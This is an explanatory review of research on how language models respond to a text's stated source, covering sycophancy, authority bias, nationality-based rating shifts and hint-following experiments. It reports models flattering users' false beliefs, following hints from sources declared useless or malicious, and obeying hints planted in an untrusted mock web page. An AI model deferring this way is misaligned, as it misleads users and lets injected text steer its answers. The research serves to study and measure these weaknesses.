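# Telling source sensitivity in language models apart from prompt salience, reliability cues, consistency pressure and in-context learning

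## What a provenance effect is and how it is measured

A large language model generates text by continuing a prompt, the text it receives as input. A prompt often combines material from several sources, such as instructions from the company that runs the service, a user's question, a page fetched by a search tool, and the model's own earlier replies. Models often treat the same passage differently when its stated source changes. For example, a model may give more weight to a quiz answer attributed to a professor than to the same answer attributed to a stranger, or grade an essay lower when the prompt names the author's country. Researchers have studied such differences mostly as sycophancy, meaning excessive deference to the user, and as authority bias. The differences are harder to interpret than to observe because changing the source usually changes other things too, such as the wording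 of the prompt or the reputation associated with a name.

The provenance of a text is its origin, such as its author, speaker, publisher or channel. The definition in *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards consortium W3C, adds that this information can be used to judge quality, reliability or trustworthiness. A provenance effect is a change in a model's behaviour when the stated origin of a text changes but the text stays the same.

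A model can pick up provenance in at least five ways. The simplest is an attribution label in the prompt, such as "a professor thinks". Chat systems also give each piece of text a role tag, which marks it as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. The turn a passage appears in also implies an author, since text in an earlier assistant turn looks like the model's own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, call this implicit attribution, in contrast to explicit attribution in words. Style can hint at origin without a label. In the experiments in *AI–AI bias*, models that had to choose between promotional texts tended to prefer those written by a language model over those written by people, though possibly because they were better written. The prompt can also contain a track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the model saw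 a twenty-week log of river forecasts from two fictional villagers. One was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, and each name had the better record equally often.

### The basic experiment

The standard test holds a passage fixed and changes only its stated source. Germani and Spitale (2025) used it in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, published that November in *Science Advances* as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) write short statements of the right position to hold on 24 topics, from mask-wearing in a pandemic to Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model wrote 50 statements per topic, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated all 4,800 statements, including its own, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement)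 and added a short explanation. The models rated every statement under ten source conditions, producing 192,000 assessments.

The rating prompt contained the topic, the words "written by" followed by a source, and the text, in that order. Only the source phrase varied between conditions. The blind condition omitted it. The other nine conditions attributed the text to an unnamed language model, to one of the four models by name and country ("Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China"), to "a person", or to a person from China, France or the US. Most of these labels were false. Every statement appeared with every label, so the labels were unrelated to the quality of the writing, and a difference between conditions could not come from the statements themselves.

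In the blind condition the four models agreed with nearly everything, whoever had written it. Average ratings stayed above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater, and most lay near 95%. (Germani and Spitale report the 0-to-1 ratings as percentages.) The labels then pulled the ratings apart, by very different amounts:

| Rating model | Unnamed language model as source, all topics | "A person from China" as source, politics and international relations |
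|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| Mistral Large | −0.85 | −4.51 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in agreement from the blind condition. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.18 points when a text was attributed to a person from China. This was the largest such drop among the four models, and DeepSeek Reasoner is the only one of them from a Chinese company.

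Some of its ratings fell to 0 when only the attribution changed. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement, written by Grok 2, in favour of recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state. It gave the statement 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese author would be expected to hold to the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave 0.95 to a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare, but 0 to the same words from "a person from the USA", because it said they did not fit the American system.

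Germani and Spitale doubt that hostility to a nationality causes this. They suggest that a model associates people from a country with their government's position and rates a statement lower when it departs from that position. The variation across topics fits this explanation fairly well. With DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese label lowered the rating of a statement about the war in Ukraine by 23.19 points but raised the ratings of statements about the war in Gaza by 1.17, which a uniform dislike of Chinese authors would not produce. Germani and Spitale also leave open the possibility that post-training rewarded models for repeating official views on sensitive subjects. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

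The design has weaknesses. Every label that named a model also gave its country. When DeepSeek Reasoner was told that it had written a statement on Taiwan, its score for the statement fell from 0.50 to 0, and either "Deepseek Reasoner" or "from China" could have caused the drop. All four models also date from late 2024 or early 2025, so the sizes of these effects are poor evidence about current systems.

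### What a changed answer can show

Suppose a model changes its answer when the prompt attributes a suggestion to a professor. The cue claim is only that the added cue changed the answer. The stronger informativeness claim is that the answer changed because the model treated professors as right more often than chance and weighted the suggestion accordingly. The identity claim is that who the source is affects the answer even when informativeness is held equal, so a professor and a dog, each with a record of 70% correct, would still affect the answer by different amounts.

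Each claim needs its own comparison. Testing the cue claim only requires comparing a prompt that contains the cue with the same prompt without it. Testing the informativeness claim requires varying one source's declared reliability, which is how often the source is right according to the prompt. Testing the identity claim requires changing the source's name while keeping its declared reliability fixed. The model must also accept the stated figure for both names, which is hard to guarantee. For example, a model might well discount the claim that a dog gets 70% of chemistry questions right.

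Germani and Spitale's results establish the cue claim, but some of them support nothing further. OpenAI's o3-mini raised its agreement by 0.67 points for "a person" and by 0.60 for a language model. These labels have contrary meanings but had nearly the same effect, as one would expect if the mere presence of a "written by" phrase caused the change. The nationality labels are better evidence, because "a person from China" and "a person from France" have the same form and differ in one word. Agreement was lower for the Chinese label across the whole dataset, so the content of the label mattered. This does not show whether informativeness or identity caused the difference. The prompts gave no source a record of accuracy, and it is unclear what accuracy would mean for a position on Taiwan. If Germani and Spitale's explanation is right, the result is closest to an identity effect, though an odd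 one, because the label changed which question the model was answering (whether the text suits its author) more than how much it trusted the text.

A model that responds to a source's reliability is using provenance. The W3C definition of provenance includes this use, and a careful human reader does the same thing when checking who wrote a medical leaflet. A study of whether a model uses information about origin at all should therefore count a response to reliability as a positive result, and perhaps as the most useful kind. Reliability is a confound when the question is whether the model favours professors as such, and a study of that question has to remove its effect first. Much disagreement over whether models are "really" sensitive to sources arises because people don't state which question they are asking.

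The same choice determines when deference counts as sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models with a fixed false claim and varied its source, the source's stated accuracy and the channel through which it arrived. They argue that deference to a user's false belief is part of the general process by which models revise answers in response to new information, and that it becomes a fault when the model gives the user's word more weight than its support warrants. They judge that support by the information the model had at the time, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can turn out to be true.

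Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to measure the excess directly. They asked models for a probability, for instance that a negotiation would end a certain way, under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of an unspecified outsider, and with the same opinion from the user. They treated the change from the first condition to the second as the effect of the opinion as evidence, and any further change in the third as sycophancy. This assumes that a user's opinion is no better informed than an outsider's. A model might reasonably suppose that a user who asks about a situation knows more about it than the prompt contains, in which case part of the further change reflects the opinion's informativeness.

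### Flip rate, rating shift and log-odds shift

The most common measure for questions with a right answer is flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that change to the wrong answer the cue endorses. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked each question once without attribution and once with a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer. They counted flips only among questions the model got right without the cue, so that errors from not knowing the answer were not counted. This restriction also excludes every case in which following the source would have helped, so Shapira and colleagues added questions that the model first got wrong, with a source endorsing the correct answer.

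*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) defines a model's truth margin as log P(true answer) − log P(false answer), and points out that a flip occurs only when the cue pushes the model towards the false answer by more than this margin. Suppose a cue lowers the margin by 1 on each of two questions with two options. If the margin starts at 0.5, the probability of the true answer falls from 62% to 38%, and the model flips. If it starts at 3, the probability falls from 95% to 88% and the model doesn't flip, so the flip rate misses this change. One model can therefore flip less often than another only because its truth margins were larger to begin with, even if both treat sources the same way.

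Some answers would also have changed anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this in eleven frontier models by replaying each conversation twice, once with a user's line of pushback and once with only that line deleted. The effect of the line is the difference between the rates at which the model changed its answer in the two versions. The control matters because even without pushback, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its earlier answer at a weighted rate that reached 26% on some items.

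For essays and political statements, where no answer is correct, the usual measure is the rating shift. Germani and Spitale compute it as the average rating under a label minus the average rating in the blind condition. The shift is easy to interpret but can mislead. Their blind ratings were near 95%, so a label could lower agreement far more than raise it. The average also doesn't show how the shift is spread across statements. A drop of 6 points could mean that a model rated every statement slightly lower, or that it rated about 93% of them the same and the rest 85 points lower, as it did with the statement on Taiwan.

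The log-odds shift avoids the threshold and much of the crowding at the ends of the scale. An answer with probability p has log-odds log(p/(1−p)), with natural logarithms here and below. The shift is the change in the endorsed answer's log-odds when the cue is added to the prompt. A shift of 1 raises an answer's probability from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%, so equal shifts look unequal in percentages. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, give an empirical reason to prefer the log scale. They appended sentences such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. In three models with between two and four billion parameters, the average shift stayed roughly constant when the probability without the cue was between 10% and 90%. Whether this holds for larger models is an open question.

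Measuring the effect this way takes more computation, because a single answer doesn't give a probability. Guo and colleagues sampled 500 answers per question and condition for two of the models and 200 for the third. An answer that never appears in the sample, or always does, has infinite log-odds, so they add half a count to both the selections and the non-selections, which gives log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)) for k selections among n answers.

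### How far a source ought to move an answer

None of these measures shows how much movement is right, and zero is right only for a source that carries no information. Guo and colleagues use Bayes' rule to set a benchmark for questions with four options. Suppose a source names the correct option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options uniformly at random. The model gives option X probability p without the source, and the source then endorses X.

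If X is correct, the source had a probability of r of naming it. If some other option is correct, X is one of three wrong options, and the source had a probability of (1−r)/3 of naming it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

new odds of X = p/(1−p) × r ÷ [(1−r)/3] = p/(1−p) × 3r/(1−r)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so the log-odds of X should shift by

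log(3r/(1−r))

and p has dropped out. The shift is the same for a question on which the model was nearly sure as for one on which it was guessing. The other three options all lose by the same factor and keep their proportions to one another.

If a source is right 70% of the time, 3r/(1−r) is 2.1/0.3, or 7, and the shift is log 7, about 1.95. An answer that the model had put at 20% has odds of 0.25, which rise to 1.75, a probability of about 64%. Moving from 20% to 64% on this source's endorsement is not an error, even if the answer turns out to be false. At r = 0.25 the ratio is 1 and the shift is 0, because a source that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions is no better than chance. Below that the shift is negative, because an endorsement from a source that does worse than chance is evidence against the option it names.

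The benchmark depends on the number of options. On a question with two, the factor of 3 disappears, and the same 70% source warrants a shift of only 0.85. The benchmark also depends on which wrong answers the source gives, and real sources tend to err towards tempting ones. If a 70% source always chose one particular wrong option when it erred, its support for that option would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3 and justify a shift of 0.85, less than half of what the formula gives. A prompt stating only that a source "has been correct on 70% of previous questions" doesn't specify how the errors are distributed, so a smaller shift than the formula requires may be consistent with a reasonable assumption about them.

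Bayes' rule serves here as a standard for comparison, not as a description of what happens inside a model. It is most useful at r = 0.25, where declared informativeness cannot account for any movement. Guo and colleagues found that two of their models moved towards the endorsed answer even there. The standard also helps test whether a source's identity matters, because two sources with the same declared r should produce the same shift. If they do not, either identity matters or the model is not using the declared r as stated. Where a prompt declares no accuracy, Atwell and colleagues derive the standard from the model's own estimates. They ask the model how likely the outcome is, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They then apply Bayes' rule to these estimates and compare the result with the model's revised probability.

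### Rival explanations

A shift of any size can still have several causes. An added sentence may make an answer more likely just by mentioning it. A placebo cue, which matches the source cue in form and position but makes no claim to authority, tests for this. A familiar name may carry a reputation that the model learned in training, which an invented source would lack. The model may also learn whom to follow from examples or a track record in the prompt, through in-context learning, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights. Consistency pressure, the tendency to keep to or rate highly an answer that the conversation presents as the model's own, may look like trust in a source. It can differ between on-policy text, which the model generated, and off-policy text, which came from elsewhere. A judge model may show self-preference, favouring its own outputs over those of others,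 because of their quality, length or familiar phrasing rather than because it recognises them as its own. Role tags, position and writing style usually vary together in a conversation, so an apparent response to one may be a response to another.

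## Whether any added cue would move the answer

The sentence "A professor thinks the answer is (C)" names a source, but it also repeats one of the options, usually just before the model has to answer, and states with some confidence that it is correct. The model may infer from it that the user wants to hear (C). Each of these could raise the probability of (C) even in a model that gave no weight to professors' opinions.

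### Mention, position, repetition and certainty

Language models give a higher probability to words that already appear in the prompt, an effect that *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls contextual entrainment. Given the unfinished sentence "Greece is located in", a model can score "Asia" higher if the prompt first states that Japan is in Asia, and "yellow" higher if it first states that bananas are yellow. Even a single random word, "Promotion", became more probable after it appeared in the prompt. A random word has no bearing on where Greece is, so the mention itself must cause the increase. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect as a difference, log P(word | context, question) − log P(word | question), and proposes that this difference is positive on average for every word in the context.

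In a multiple-choice question, every option's letter already appears in the prompt, so a hint only makes one letter more frequent and more recent. Researchers can vary this unintentionally. SycEval, a benchmark that records whether a model changes its answer after a user objects, compares objections raised in reply to the model's answer with objections raised in advance. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that only the advance version names an answer. A difference between the two could therefore come from the timing or the naming, and the audit adds the condition that separates them.

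Position also matters, though the evidence is less clear than it looks. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 8 billion parameters on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each prompt contained a short biography of an invented expert and the expert's claim that a wrong option was correct. Each question was repeated for each of its three wrong options, which gave 855 prompts per condition. With the same wording, more answers matched the claim when it came after the biography than when it came before, by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points depending on the model.

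The main text of the study describes this as moving the claim from before the question to after it. The prompt definitions in its appendix, however, put the question first in both orders and swap only the claim and the biography. If the appendix is right, the result compares a claim right before the request for an answer with a claim one sentence further away. A third order, with the biography before the question and the claim after it, also puts the claim last. If nearness to the answer were the whole cause, this order should have raised agreement by about the same amount. In three of the Llama models, agreement was 4.5 to 8.9 points higher than with the order that ends with the biography. But in Qwen3-8B the two orders were almost level (57.0% and 56.8%), and in the base version of Llama 3.1 agreement was lower (46.9% against 50.4%). In those two models, the claim seems to have more effect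 when it directly follows the biography, perhaps because the text then makes clear who is speaking.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran prompts with two experts. When both the one-expert and two-expert prompts put the question first and the claims last, adding the second expert raised agreement by between 5 points (Llama 3.1 Instruct) and 25 points (the base version of Llama 3.0). They interpret this as the pressure of corroboration, but they did not include a control in which one expert makes the same claim twice. The second expert also repeats the answer, so a model that merely responded to repetition would show the same rise.

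Confidence is harder to isolate, because a change in tone usually also changes the kind of utterance the model has to answer. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) came closest to holding the content constant. It rewrote each of 40 debatable yes/no questions as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. The beliefs and convictions appeared in both the first person ("I believe that ...") and the third ("The user believes that ..."), and every assertion also had a negated version. Together with the original questions, this made 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each responded to every prompt ten times, and two judge models scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

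Questions scored close to zero, and assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. A question such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" contains nearly the same words as the matching statement, so mentioning the claim can't by itself explain the gap. But the scoring may explain part of it, because the judges looked for excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preference, and a neutral question expresses no preference to agree with. The study also measured the manner of replies on matters of opinion, which is quite different from measuring whether a model abandons a correct answer.

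Among assertions, the scores rose from statements to beliefs to convictions, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy increases with the user's certainty. On the scale of their statistical model, the estimates were −0.14, 0.72 and 0.82. Nearly all of the rise comes with the words "I believe" or "The user believes", which attribute the claim to the user but in ordinary English make it weaker than a flat statement. The large step may therefore be an effect of attribution, with only the small step from belief to conviction due to certainty.

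A cleaner comparison attributes the opinion to the same person and varies how confident that person sounds. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions and added a user's opinion in 21 wordings, including "I am very sure that the answer is X" and "I am not very sure that the answer is X". The unsure version was the least persuasive of the 21, whether X was right or wrong. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, likewise found that suggestions influenced six models more when their wording expressed more commitment. They compared wordings that push towards a position with wordings that push away from it, to cancel out the effect of the content.

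Older models did not always respond this way. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) reported that expressions of certainty in a prompt lowered accuracy, and examined The Pile, a large collection of training text, for an explanation. Phrases such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared there 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. People who write "I'm sure" online are often asking for help, and a model that imitates its training text could learn to associate the phrase with asking for help.

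### Controls that change one thing at a time

Each of these explanations has a control that changes only one part of the cue. The examples in the table vary the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is (C)".

| Control | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo cue | "The third option is labelled (C)" | Whether naming the option is enough |
| Moved cue | The same sentence placed before the question | Whether the effect depends on nearness to the answer |
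| Reworded cue | "A professor suspects that it may be (C)" | Whether tone or phrasing is responsible |
| Negated cue | "A professor thinks the answer is not (C)" | Whether the model responds to the meaning or only to the letter |
| Absurd source | "My dog thinks the answer is (C)" | Whether the source has to be competent |

The negated cue is the simplest of these. If the model only copies a letter it has seen, "not (C)" should raise the probability of (C) about as much as the original cue does, but if the model responds to the cue's meaning, the probability should fall.

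If a model follows an absurd source, this is weaker evidence than it appears that any added cue would move the answer, because the cue still carries information. A user who writes "My dog thinks the answer is (C)" has chosen the letter, and a sensible reader might take the dog as a joke and (C) as the user's own guess. A placebo cue avoids this problem only if it contains no claim about which answer is right.

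Rewording can also change the question being asked, as the strongest wording in Seo and colleagues' experiment did. "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" cut accuracy by 0.29 when X was wrong, from 0.57 to 0.28. The next strongest wording, which credited the claim to an unnamed expert, cut it by 0.16. Seo and colleagues take the first result as a sign that models yield to an opinion presented as shared. But X is the correct answer to the literal question "What do we think the answer is?", because the user has just said so.

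### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues ran the most detailed test of an absurd source. They used three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, which write out a chain of thought before answering. For each model they picked 800 MMLU questions and one target option per question, whether or not the target was correct. They chose the pairs so that the model's probability of picking the target without a hint was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The hint about the professor ended with "What do you think?", and the other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog".

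The dog's hint had a large effect, raising the target's log-odds by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, compared with 3.86 and 3.42 for the professor's. The friend's hint had nearly the same effect as the dog's in all three models. If Qwen would otherwise pick an option 25% of the time, the dog's hint would raise that to 79% and the professor's to 94%. By the Bayesian benchmark for four-option questions, the dog would have to be right 79% of the time and the professor 94% to justify these shifts.

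About three-fifths of the professor's effect remained when the source was a dog instead. At most that fraction was independent of the professor's standing, since some of it may reflect trust in the user who cited the dog. The remaining two-fifths, about 1.4 log-odds units in each of these two models, depends on how the source is described. This comparison is imperfect because "a professor" is a stranger to the user while "my friend" and "my dog" are not, and no condition used "my professor" or "a dog".

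The experiment included no placebo sentence, so the shift common to all three hints includes the effects of everything they share: the repeated letter, the assertion, the position and the question "What do you think?" Next-word copying, as in the experiments on contextual entrainment, is a less natural explanation here than in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who read the answer directly off the next-word probabilities after "My answer is". In the dog experiment, the mentioned letter had to keep its advantage through a long chain of reasoning. Some of those chains contain invented justifications for the hint. Qwen wrote in one that the dog might know basic physics, and SmolLM3 wrote in another that the user was probably no expert "but their dog is".

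### Source strength and shared susceptibility

The average hides a wide spread. In Qwen the dog's effect had a standard deviation of about 1.2 log-odds units across questions, and in Gemma about 1.4, partly from sampling noise. Changing the question can thus matter as much as replacing the dog with a professor. Guo and colleagues describe the shift for question q, suggested option i and source s as a sum:

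shift(q, i, s) = α(s) + η(q, i)

The model has one source strength α(s) for each source and one susceptibility η(q, i) for each pair of question and option, which is the same for every source. Pairs with a positive η are easier to sway than average. For a pair with η = −1, the Qwen averages would predict a shift of 2.86 from the professor and 1.40 from the dog. In the model, as in the Bayesian benchmark, the other three options are assumed to keep their proportions to each other. Observed answers fit this assumption closely, although the proportions sharpened or flattened a little in some conditions.

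If susceptibility is shared across sources, the questions on which the dog has a large effect should also be those on which the friend does. The correlation between the dog's and the friend's shifts was 0.86 in Qwen, 0.89 in Gemma and 0.78 in SmolLM3. The professor's shifts correlated with the average of the other two at 0.75, 0.83 and 0.78, respectively. Using the same no-hint answers as the baseline for every source can inflate such correlations, because a chance error in the baseline moves all the shifts together. Guo and colleagues removed this bias by using a separate portion of the no-hint runs for each source.

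They also tested whether the sum could predict hidden answers, which a correlation alone doesn't show. For each pair, they hid the answers for one source, such as all the model's answers after the professor's hint. They then estimated the pair's susceptibility from the answers after the friend's and the dog's hints, and the professor's strength from other pairs. From these estimates they predicted the full distribution of hidden answers. They measured the error as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction moves away from the observed frequencies, and compared it with the error of a simpler model that used only source strength.

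| Model | Error with source strength only | Error with shared susceptibility added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.057 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.076 | 0.027 |

The error fell by a factor of about three to four. A model's reaction to a dog on a particular question helps considerably in predicting its reaction to a professor on that question.

This is hard to explain by the source's informativeness, because under the benchmark a source with a fixed accuracy should produce the same shift on every question. The model might trust a professor more on some subjects than on others, but that would not explain why the professor's pattern matches the dog's. The shared pattern must come from the question, the option, or how the model handles suggestions generally.

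### Sources declared useless, negated or hostile

A further experiment removed the professor and the dog and varied only the stated accuracy of an independent predictor. In the prompt, the predictor was right with a given probability and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options, and its choice followed. Because the prompt specifies how the errors are distributed, the Bayesian benchmark applies exactly if the model accepts the description. Qwen and Gemma each answered 200 questions under nine stated accuracies, and the target on each question stayed the same.

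| Declared accuracy | Benchmark shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

If a predictor is never right, the option it names must be wrong. Yet Qwen chose the target option 49% of the time without a hint and 79% of the time after such a predictor named it. Both models also moved strongly towards the named option when the predictor was no more accurate than chance.

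Both models used the declared accuracy, but only slightly. As it rose from 5% to 95%, Qwen's shift grew by 1.46 log-odds units and Gemma's by 0.40, while the benchmark grew by 5.89. Qwen therefore showed about a quarter of the warranted response and Gemma about 7%. The errors were mostly at low declared accuracies. At 95%, Qwen's shift almost exactly matched the benchmark, so it would have looked well calibrated in an experiment that used only a highly reliable source.

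People don't usually report a prediction they consider worthless, so a model trained on human conversation may treat whatever the user mentions as relevant. This charitable reading could explain a positive shift at 25%, but it is a poor explanation at 0%, where the relevant use of the hint is to eliminate an option.

The models can move away from a named answer when the negation is direct. "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" lowered the target's log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A model that only copied the letter would have raised them, so copying cannot be the main cause of the professor's effect, though it could still contribute. If mentioning the target adds a fixed amount to its log-odds in both the affirmative and negated versions, and the meaning adds or subtracts an equal amount, then the fixed part is half the sum of the two shifts, or about 0.4 in Qwen and 1.0 in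 Gemma. The assumption of equal force is doubtful because ruling out one of four options differs from picking one, so a placebo sentence is still needed to measure the effect of mention alone.

Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The letter, assertion and position were the same as in the dog's hint, but the average shift dropped to 0.44 in both models, so the description of the source evidently matters a great deal when it is blunt enough. The shift should arguably have been negative, but it was positive on some questions and negative on others. Questions susceptible to ordinary hints tended to be susceptible to this one too, with correlations of 0.48 in Qwen and 0.55 in Gemma, well below those between the dog's and friend's hints. Qwen's responses to ordinary hints could even be used to find questions where it was more vulnerable to the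 malicious one. On the fifth of its wrong-target questions where the friend's hint had worked best, the malicious hint raised the wrong answer's probability by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a comparable random selection.

### Whether training could produce the pattern

Many chat models are trained partly with rewards for responses people like, and people tend to like agreement. Guo and colleagues asked whether such a reward could turn a justified response to a good source into an unjustified response to every source. They couldn't check this in their three language models, which came without the necessary intermediate versions, so they trained a very small transformer, the type of network that language models use, on an artificial task.

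The task had 800 questions with four possible answers each, and hints from a strong and a weak source. In the first phase, the network learned to treat the sources correctly, so that a hint from the strong source, which was right about 47.5% of the time, raised the log-odds of its answer by 1, and a hint from the weak source, which was right only as often as chance, left them unchanged. The next phase gave the network the same reward for picking the hinted answer whichever source the hint came from, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. After 5,000 updates, the weak source had a substantial positive effect, though the strong source's effect was still larger.

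This resembles the dog and the professor. The trained network's shift is exactly A + B − C, where A is the response to the hint before the reward phase, B is the change this phase makes to the answer on the hinted prompt, and C is the change it makes to the answer on the same question *without* a hint. The reward phase never showed the network an unhinted question, but its unhinted answers drifted because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Every source's shift is measured from that drifted baseline, which can make susceptibility look more shared than it is. In the version of the task with no built-in differences between questions, the two sources' shifts correlated at about 0.80, but at only 0.32 once the drift was added back.

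Some of a question's apparent susceptibility to hints may therefore come from a change in how the model answers without a hint. Sampling the baseline more often would not help, because the drift is not sampling noise. We don't know whether this happened in Qwen or Gemma. The artificial network shows only that an even-handed reward is enough to create the pattern, and Guo and colleagues chose the 5,000-update version because its curves resembled those of the language models.

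The small size of the three language models is a more serious limit. Seo and colleagues covered a much wider range, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, plus the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Every model they tested was more accurate after a correct opinion than without one, and less accurate after a wrong one. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often. Averaged over the models, accuracy varied by at most 0.02 depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert in the field, an expert in another field or no expert at all, although all three versions moved the answers. A response that depends little on the speaker's credentials is therefore not peculiar to tiny models. It has not been tested whether the response in larger models still takes the form of a source strength plus a shared susceptibility.

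### Salience, obedience or a trained habit

If a model follows a hint whether it is attributed to a professor, a friend or a dog, there are at least three possible causes. The hint may make one option more salient, so that the model's reasoning starts from that option or returns to it. The model may take the hint as an instruction about what to answer. Or reward training may have taught the model to go along with hints regardless of how it judges them.

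A simple preference for mentioned letters cannot explain the result with the negated cue, but a subtler effect of salience could. A model that starts by looking for reasons why (C) might be right may find some and then search less thoroughly for reasons to choose the other options. "Not (C)" would instead lead it to look for reasons against (C). Adding a placebo sentence that draws attention to an option without judging it, or a request to consider (C) carefully before answering, would test this explanation. If either addition moves the answer nearly as far as the dog cue does, attention explains most of that cue's effect.

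The reasoning texts contain direct signs of obedience. In one case, after the malicious hint, Gemma wrote that it had to "adhere to the instruction" and select the malicious actor's letter. In another, Qwen's reasoning also treated the sentence as an instruction. These are selected examples, and a stated reason may not be the real one. If obedience were the main cause, an explicit counter-instruction should cancel the effect. Guo and colleagues placed the professor's and the dog's hints in a mock web page and warned the model that the excerpt was untrusted and that it should neither rely on the excerpt's answer nor follow its instructions. The shifts fell by 43% to 53% but stayed clearly positive, from 0.99 for the dog in Qwen to 2.06 for the professor in Gemma. The warning both lowers the source's reliability and countermands the supposed instruction, so either could explain the reduction.

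A related experiment also casts doubt on obedience as a full explanation. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge between two parties, one of whom was the user, and told them to ignore that fact or not to be sycophantic. Qwen2.5-7B still strongly favoured the user under every instruction. GPT-4.1 favoured the user less than before under most instructions, but became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic. An instruction can evidently change a model's answer without restoring the one it would have given without knowing the source.

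To test whether hint-following is trained, we can compare a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. When a single expert endorsed a wrong answer, the base version of Llama 3.0 matched the expert in 34% to 46% of cases, depending on the order of the prompt, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 67% to 80%. Llama 3.1 showed a similar gap. Later training therefore strengthens the response. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not include a condition without a claim, so it is unclear how many of the base model's matches were errors it would have made anyway. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to do what it is told, so obedience and a trained habit of agreeing are equally plausible explanations.

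To tell those two apart, the experimenter has to keep the hint and change the request. The user could say that the professor's remark got into the prompt by accident and ask for an independent answer, without commenting on how good the professor is. A model that had read the hint as an instruction should then ignore it, but a model with a trained habit should still follow it. Running the same prompts, with and without the hint, on versions of the model saved before and after the reward stage would show whether that stage created the habit or strengthened an existing response.

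## Source names as signs of reliability

A hint attributed to a professor influences a model more than one attributed to a dog, and the most ordinary explanation is that professors are more often right. Training text contains a lot of information about who tends to be right, in book reviews, published corrections, scientists' citations and jokes about tabloids. A model trained on this text can use a source's name to estimate its accuracy, so the prompt doesn't have to state how accurate Reuters is.

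Suppose a model has learned to expect a news agency to be right on 90% of four-option questions and a gossip site on 40%. By the Bayesian benchmark, the agency's endorsement should raise an answer's log-odds by 3.30 and the gossip site's by 0.69. This difference would look like a strong preference for the agency, even if the model treated any two equally accurate publishers alike. A preference for one publisher over another therefore doesn't distinguish the informativeness claim from the identity claim.

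Researchers know little about how training produces these associations. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026; *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) tested one simple explanation by counting how often the names of news outlets occur together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not explain which outlets the models preferred. Fox News had high counts and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. The content of the text about an outlet presumably matters more than how often its name appears with the phrase. Later training matters too, since two models built on the same base version of Llama 3.1 had markedly different preferences.

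### Ranks of expertise

Job titles carry reputations, as names do. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times followed by a line in which a person of a stated rank endorsed an answer. The endorsed answer was correct four times and wrong four times. The medical ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician.

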